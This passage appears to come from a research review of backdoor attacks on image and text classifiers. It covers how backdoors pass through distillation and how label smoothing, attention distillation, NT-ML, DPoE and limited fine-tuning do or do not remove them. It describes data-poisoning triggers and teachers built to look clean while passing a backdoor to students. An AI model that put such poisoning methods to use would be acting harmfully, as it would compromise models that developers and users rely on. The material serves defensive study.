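The backdoor can also pass through clean images if they already contain the trigger. *INK* (2023) uses natural image features as triggers and reports that the attack succeeds about as often in the student as in the teacher, or more often. It describes the teacher as a "poisoned labeler" whose labels for ordinary images carry the attack. softFLIP had a similar effect, but in that case the attacker wrote the soft labels directly. The risk may be higher when the student and teacher have similar architectures. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) reports that such students kept most of the backdoor under a comparison method and more than 10% of it under the paper's own defence.

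#### Triggers that work without a backdoor

Some earlier attacks may appear to transfer from teacher to student only because of the trigger they use. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes an ordinary, unpoisoned model misclassify most images. If an attack uses such a pattern as its trigger, the student will misclassify triggered images even if it inherited nothing from the teacher.

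The Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack, which Ge and colleagues published in 2021, trains the teacher together with a stand-in student and optimises the trigger to work on both. Its code wasn't public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version. On CIFAR-10, most of the clean models they tested assigned 94% to 97% of images with this version's trigger to the target class. When Wang and Zhao weakened the trigger until it had no effect on a clean teacher, the attack's success rate on the distilled student fell to 6.7%.

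On the ImageNet subset, the same trigger had almost no effect on clean models, and the attack still reached a success rate of 54% to 62% in ordinary students. But the attack cut the teacher's clean accuracy to 27%, which any user would notice.

SCAR, a 2025 attack, is designed to produce a teacher that appears clean but passes an active backdoor to its student. A defender who tests only the teacher would miss it. Wang and Zhao tried a simplified version and got attack success on the student above 50% only with triggers that already raised a clean model's target-class predictions by about 88 points. With their own weak trigger, success was about 2%. They conclude that SCAR mostly hides an adversarial perturbation in the teacher. That is reasonable for the simplified version, but they left out the stand-in student and the joint optimisation, so the full attack could do more.

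Because of these results, experimenters need to test the same trigger on a student distilled from a clean teacher before attributing another student's errors to an inherited backdoor. In *BackWeak*'s main experiments, the trigger's success rate on such control students was only about 2% to 5%.

### Distillation as repair

A defender can also use a teacher to remove a backdoor from an existing model. The best-known early method, Li and colleagues' *Neural Attention Distillation*, first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on a small clean dataset. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original network becomes the student.

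The student learns from correct hard labels and from the teacher's attention maps. An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most strongly. It adds up the squares of the activations at each position:

attention at a position = Σᵢ (activation of channel i)²

Training rescales the student's and teacher's attention maps to the same overall size and penalises the distance between them. To reduce this penalty, a student that concentrates on the corner with the trigger has to shift its attention towards the rest of the image. The teacher provides no soft labels, so the method's success is not evidence either way about whether soft labels remove backdoors.

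With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, attention distillation reduced average attack success over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced average attack success only to 37.4%. With only 1% clean data, attention distillation reduced it to 35.9%.

A teacher can weaken a backdoor even if it isn't very accurate. Five teachers trained from scratch on the small clean dataset had accuracies of 61% to 65%, but all of them reduced a BadNets backdoor's success rate to below 5%. They also lowered the student's clean accuracy from 85.7% to between 74.5% and 79.1%, so a fine-tuned copy is usually the better choice. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) also found that a fine-tuned teacher worked best for repairing encoders, networks that turn images into features that other classifiers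 use.

Attention distillation also works against the *BackWeak* attack, but with a greater loss of accuracy. When Wang and Zhao applied it to their ResNet-34 teacher, attack success fell from 99.97% to 5.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 70.7%. A student distilled from the repaired teacher had an attack success rate of 3.3%. Its accuracy was 85.7%, about four points lower than that of a student distilled from the unrepaired teacher.

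#### Soft labels without the suspicious class

In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) use soft labels for repair, and their method shows why the full soft label isn't enough. They first train a network on the poisoned dataset in the usual way, so it learns the backdoor. They then train further on the same images, using the network's own probabilities as labels but leaving out the class the dataset assigns to each image.

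Suppose the network sees an image of a horse with the trigger and assigns 0.98 to "bird", 0.015 to "horse" and 0.005 to all other classes together. The full soft label favors "bird". If the defender removes "bird" and rescales the rest, "horse" gets 0.75. This works because a backdoored network often retains evidence of the true class. In Huo and Wolter's BadNets model, the true class was among the top two for more than 80% of triggered images.

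This step reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 78.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The effect varied widely across attacks. The success rate of BadNets fell only from 97.9% to 91.2%, while that of the label-consistent attack fell from 99.97% to 45.9%. Training in this stage does not directly raise or lower the omitted class's score, which may explain why most of the backdoors survived.

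Huo and Wolter also tried the network's soft labels with every class included. With these labels, the triggered images stayed grouped together in a plot of the network's internal features, whereas removing the labelled class moved some of them towards their true classes. They don't report an attack success rate for the full soft labels, but the comparison suggests that the benefit came from removing the false label and that softening it did little.

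The remaining repair needs clean data. The original network and the partly repaired one train each other. The partly repaired network learns the original's soft labels at a temperature of 2, and the original learns the partly repaired network's internal features. Both also learn from correct hard labels. The table gives average attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets, for a clean set 5% the size of the training data.

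| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.4% (91.1%) | 77.8% (97.0%) | 83.9% (71.6%) |
| Fine-tuning | 13.2% (84.4%) | 35.1% (97.1%) | 9.1% (59.8%) |
| Attention distillation | 12.0% (86.9%) | 25.1% (97.0%) | 3.3% (60.8%) |
| *NT-ML* | 3.3% (88.0%) | 3.8% (96.6%) | 3.9% (66.3%) |

*NT-ML* had the lowest attack success on two datasets and kept more accuracy than the older attention distillation method on the third. Its advantage was clearest against attacks that attention distillation handled poorly, such as the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 44.9% of the time after attention distillation and 1.9% after *NT-ML*.

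Mutual training worked better than distilling in only one direction. When the original network stayed fixed as the teacher, the student became accurate but kept a high attack success rate, so a backdoored teacher's soft labels can preserve a backdoor even when the student trains on clean images. When the partly repaired network was the teacher, both attack success and clean accuracy were low.

A model can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify many triggered images. After *NT-ML*, the model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned only 3.6% of images with the reflection trigger to the target class, but it classified just 43.7% of them correctly. Huo and Wolter attribute this to the reflections, which make the original objects hard to recognise. They leave open how well the method would work against an attacker who expects it.

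## Evidence from text classifiers

Nearly all the experiments so far used images. Text classifiers sort reviews, tweets or news items into classes, and an attacker can poison their training data in much the same way. But the triggers look different, there are often only two classes, and the developer usually starts from a pretrained language model. Few studies have directly tested label smoothing on poisoned text, and the most informative one combines smoothing with another defence, so the evidence is weaker than for images.

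### How text changes the problem

An attacker who poisons film reviews can insert a rare string such as "cf", add a fixed sentence, or rephrase the whole review. In a syntactic attack, every poisoned text follows one grammatical pattern, such as an opening subordinate clause ("when you watch it closely, the film falls apart"). Other attacks rewrite the text in a recognisable style, such as that of the Bible.

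A trigger word is either in the text or not, so the earlier toy model of a weakened trigger has no exact counterpart for text classifiers. Softening the poisoned labels may therefore reduce the attack's reliability less than it does with images. The nearest equivalent to a weakened trigger is probably a trigger word in a long text, where the many other words dilute its effect.

Rephrasing also changes what a text conveys, so a model with no backdoor makes mistakes on triggered inputs too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *From Shortcuts to Triggers* on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. BERT, a pretrained language model, assigned 11% of sentences with a rare word and 25% of rephrased sentences to the target class after fine-tuning on clean data. A defence that reduces a syntactic attack's success rate to 25% on this dataset may therefore have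 removed the whole backdoor.

Although fine-tuning is short, it can still cause severe overfitting to the trigger, as Liu and colleagues found after training for three epochs. When they rephrased and relabelled 20% of a set of tweets, BERT gave the target class almost 100% confidence on most poisoned examples.

### Smoothing with two classes

With two classes and α = 0.1, the smoothed label is 0.95 for the labelled class and 0.05 for the other. The logit gap that minimizes the loss is ln 19, or about 2.9, compared with 4.5 for ten classes. As before, smoothing every label lowers the model's confidence, but the attacker's class still gets the highest probability.

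With two classes, an attacker who softens only the poisoned labels has less freedom than with ten. Any weight not given to the target class goes to the true class, so the target always needs more than half to outweigh it.

Peng and colleagues introduce their attack with a soft label that gives one class 0.4 and the other 0.6. They point out that an attacker could imitate this label by repeating a poisoned input and giving 40% of the copies one label and 60% the other. In a text dataset, a search for duplicates would find those copies. Their attack avoids this problem by relabeling different inputs at random. To set the target confidence, they add 0.1 to a clean model's highest class probability and cap the result at 0.6. With two classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.5, so the formula always gives 0.6.

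With two classes, a prediction of 0.6 has nearly the maximum entropy, so a detector like STRIP would probably miss an input that produces it. But it is unusual for a classifier to be this undecided about a plainly negative review, so a defender could look for that instead. Peng and colleagues tested only images, so these are predictions about text.

### Label smoothing inside a two-model defence

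Liu and colleagues tested smoothing as an optional part of a defence called DPoE. The defender trains two models together on the poisoned data. A shallow model, built from only the first few layers of BERT, is meant to learn the trigger. The main model is meant to learn everything else, and the defender uses only the main model afterwards. During training, the two models' probabilities, b for the shallow model and p for the main one, are combined into a single prediction:

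combined prediction = softmax(log p + β · log b)

The weight β sets how much the shallow model contributes to the combined prediction. Suppose β is 1 and a negative review containing "cf" is falsely labeled "positive". The shallow model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is 0.99, so training pushes the main model toward "positive" with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 if it were trained alone. When the shallow model gives both labels equal probability on a clean review, the combined prediction equals the main model's own, and the main model learns normally.

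Like label smoothing, this method weakens the training signal once a prediction is confident enough, but it does so only for examples that a shallow model finds easy, ideally the poisoned ones, rather than for every example.

The poisoned labels are still wrong, so Liu and colleagues tried four remedies for label noise on top of the two-model method, including label smoothing, to limit the harm to clean accuracy. The table gives the two-model method's attack success rate without and then with smoothing. The figure in brackets is for BERT trained on clean data and shows how often the triggered text reaches the target class without a backdoor. OffensEval contains tweets labelled offensive or not, and AG News has four news topics.

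| Trigger and poisoning rate | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, 5% | 10.0% → 10.0% (11.2%) | 12.1% → 5.8% (7.1%) | 1.0% → 0.5% (0.7%) |
| Fixed sentence, 5% | 18.2% → 23.9% (21.9%) | 15.4% → 6.8% (6.1%) | 0.4% → 0% (0.7%) |
| Syntactic, 20% | 29.1% → 18.0% (25.2%) | 10.0% → 6.0% (5.3%) | 12.7% → 0.05% (5.2%) |
| All three mixed, 20% | 28.4% → 19.0% (20.6%) | 6.4% → 10.6% (4.9%) | 9.7% → 4.9% (2.1%) |

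Without any defence, each of these attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. The two-model method alone cut the average success rate from 98.9% to 12.8%, and adding smoothing lowered it to 8.8%, slightly below the 9.3% average for models trained on clean data. The shallow model therefore provided almost all of the protection, leaving only a few points for smoothing to remove.

Attack success fell in nine of the twelve comparisons and clearly rose in two. Clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points on average, with the largest gain on AG News with the rare-word trigger, from 89.8% to 93.7%. Each figure is a single value, and the changes go in both directions on the same dataset, so I would not draw strong conclusions from any one comparison.

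Soft labels weren't necessary for the gain either. R-Drop, which trains the model to give consistent predictions when random parts of the network are switched off, brought average attack success to 8.5%. Giving less weight to examples the shallow model is very confident about brought it to 9.6%. A fourth remedy, which adds a loss with the roles of label and prediction reversed, left it at 14.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single remedy is consistently best. They used R-Drop for the much larger Llama 2 model.

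#### Why the result may not carry over

The experiment has no run with smoothing alone, and Liu and colleagues don't give the smoothing factor. There is also reason to expect smoothing to act differently inside this method.

In the earlier example of the review containing "cf", if the defender smooths the label of the combined prediction with α = 0.1, the target probability for "positive" is 0.95, a logit gap of 2.9. The shallow model alone gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, a gap of 4.6. To match the target, the main model has to contribute −1.7, which means giving "positive" a probability of 16%. Smoothing would then train the main model to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class.

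The same loss also makes the shallow model less confident, so the correction may be smaller than this in practice. It could still explain the oddest result in the table, which is that smoothing cut the syntactic attack's success rate on AG News to 0.05%, far below the 5.2% for a model trained without poisoned data. Ordinary smoothing has no second model that could overshoot, so it doesn't push predictions away from the target label in this way.

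### Training less

Another group of defences keeps the labels hard and stops the model from fitting the data too closely. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues observed that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, learns a poisoned dataset in two stages. It first learns the task, which raises clean accuracy, and then learns the trigger. A defender who limits training to the first stage should get a useful classifier with little or no backdoor.

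The experiments tested three ways for the defender to limit training: using fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate, or reducing how much of the model can change. For the third, a small added network generates all the changes to the model through a bottleneck, whose width ranges from 256 numbers down to one. The loss function is the same throughout.

The bottleneck worked very well against rare-word triggers. In one test on SST-2, narrowing it from 32 to 4 reduced attack success from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.7%. It was less effective against other triggers. The table shows attack success on SST-2, with clean accuracy in brackets.

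| Limit on training | Fixed sentence | Bible style |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 100% (94.6%) | 86.0% (94.7%) |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 42.2% (92.8%) | 60.9% (91.4%) |
| 10 epochs | 99.9% (94.9%) | 86.2% (94.2%) |
| 1 epoch | 35.2% (90.8%) | 61.8% (93.8%) |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% (94.8%) | 86.2% (94.2%) |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 60.8% (91.6%) | 42.2% (91.8%) |

The best limit depends on the trigger. In their comparison with four other defences, Zhu and colleagues use the narrow bottleneck's result for the fixed sentence and the low learning rate's result for the Bible style. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a limit this way. The protection also weakens as the poisoning rate rises. With a bottleneck of 1, the syntactic attack succeeded 42% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10% and 66% at 20%. Some of these successes are ordinary errors on rephrased text,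 as the clean BERT models showed.

#### How far smoothing resembles underfitting

Smoothing probably doesn't give the same protection as these limits, although both have a reputation for preventing overfitting, because its effect on training is much smaller. Early in training, smoothing with α = 0.1 acts like a 10% cut in the learning rate. When Zhu and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 20, the fixed-sentence attack still succeeded 94% of the time. Its success rate fell to 61% only when they cut the learning rate by a factor of 40. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning language models, reduces the effect of smoothing further. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 0.9 changes almost nothing.

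Later in training, smoothing may even help the backdoor, because it stops clean examples that the model already fits from influencing training but hardly reduces the influence of poisoned ones. In the two-stage account, this happens just as the model is about to learn the trigger. Training for fewer epochs or using a narrow bottleneck limits the influence of both clean and poisoned examples.

The two-stage account also seems to conflict with DPoE, which relies on the shallow model learning the trigger before the task. This may be because the models differ. A few layers of BERT can detect a rare word but may classify reviews poorly, while the full pretrained network already has most of what it needs for the task. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation for earlier image experiments in which networks fitted the poison first. Those networks weren't pretrained on ImageNet or trained with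 a low learning rate.

#### What underfitting costs

A model that ignores a rare trigger is likely to ignore other rare patterns too. Zhu and colleagues showed this by mixing 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items, about 6% of the data. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news. For a hate speech classifier, the rare pattern might be a dialect or a new insult, and poor performance on it would barely lower overall clean accuracy.

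Limiting the changes to a model can also make it less secure if the backdoor is already in it. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers an attacker who plants the backdoor in the pretrained weights before the developer downloads them, and warns that methods which update only a few parameters may leave the model vulnerable to this attack. The limit that keeps the model from learning a trigger in the training data could also keep fine-tuning from overwriting an existing backdoor. Which threat matters more depends on whether the developer trusts the data or the pretrained model.

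### Rewarding uncertainty and correcting labels

A maximum entropy loss comes closer to label smoothing, since it rewards the model directly for being uncertain. Researchers have used it to neutralise backdoors while fine-tuning a pretrained model. In its simplest form, the training loss is

cross-entropy with the hard label − λ · entropy of the prediction

where λ is the weight on uncertainty. Equal-looking settings of λ and α have very different effects. With two classes, the loss is lowest when the logit gap times the probability of the labelled class equals 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, this gives a confidence of about 99.995%, compared with 95% for smoothing with α = 0.1. To reach 95%, λ has to be about 0.36. The reason is that the entropy reward is never worth more than λ · ln 2, while the smoothing penalty keeps growing as the model becomes more certain.

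Like smoothing, this simple form leaves the attacker's class with the highest probability if the fine-tuning data contain the poison. If the backdoor is in the downloaded weights and the new data are clean, the extra uncertainty might help weaken it. The method has not worked against every attack, and it performs poorly against those that poison a model's layers individually.

*NCL* (2023) changes suspected labels outright, which is simple with two classes because a wrong label can only be the other one. Across four attacks on text, the correction step caught 33% to 83% of the poisoned labels and wrongly flagged about 10% to 23% of the clean ones. On SST-2, correction alone reduced a basic attack's success from 100% to 69.9%, and clean accuracy from 91.4% to 89.1%. Adding training on noisy copies of the text reduced the attack's success to 48.3%. Unlike smoothing, correction can remove the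 attacker's majority among triggered examples, but the poisoned labels it missed were evidently enough to preserve much of the backdoor.

*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) tests label smoothing on some of the same datasets, using BERT and a smaller distilled version. It tests against adversarial examples, where the attacker rewords an input after training. The training data contain no planted trigger, so the results don't show how smoothing affects a backdoor.

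### Sampled text and full distributions

Generative language models choose each token from a vocabulary much as a classifier chooses a class, so they offer a limited comparison between hard and soft labels. A student model can learn from text that a teacher model wrote, which amounts to a hard label at each step, or from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which are soft labels.

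Training on the teacher's full distribution is equivalent on average to training on text sampled from that distribution, provided it is unaltered, for the same reason that relabelling at random imitates a soft label. The two methods differ when data is limited. Suppose a backdoor slightly changes the teacher's behaviour on ordinary text, so that it gives an unusual token a probability of 0.001 in a certain context. The full distribution includes that 0.001 every time the context occurs. If the context occurs 200 times in sampled text, there is an 82% chance that the token never follows it, and the token is certain to be absent if the teacher always writes its most likely token.

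Sampled text should therefore filter out some of the faint signals that carried the *BackWeak* backdoor between image models, but it gives no protection when the teacher's most likely output is what the attacker wants. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* found that many older language-model backdoors don't survive distillation on clean data, so a fair test would need one that does, with the same prompts for both students. For text classifiers, the test proposed earlier for image students, which compares training on full probabilities with training on the top class alone, would take little compute.
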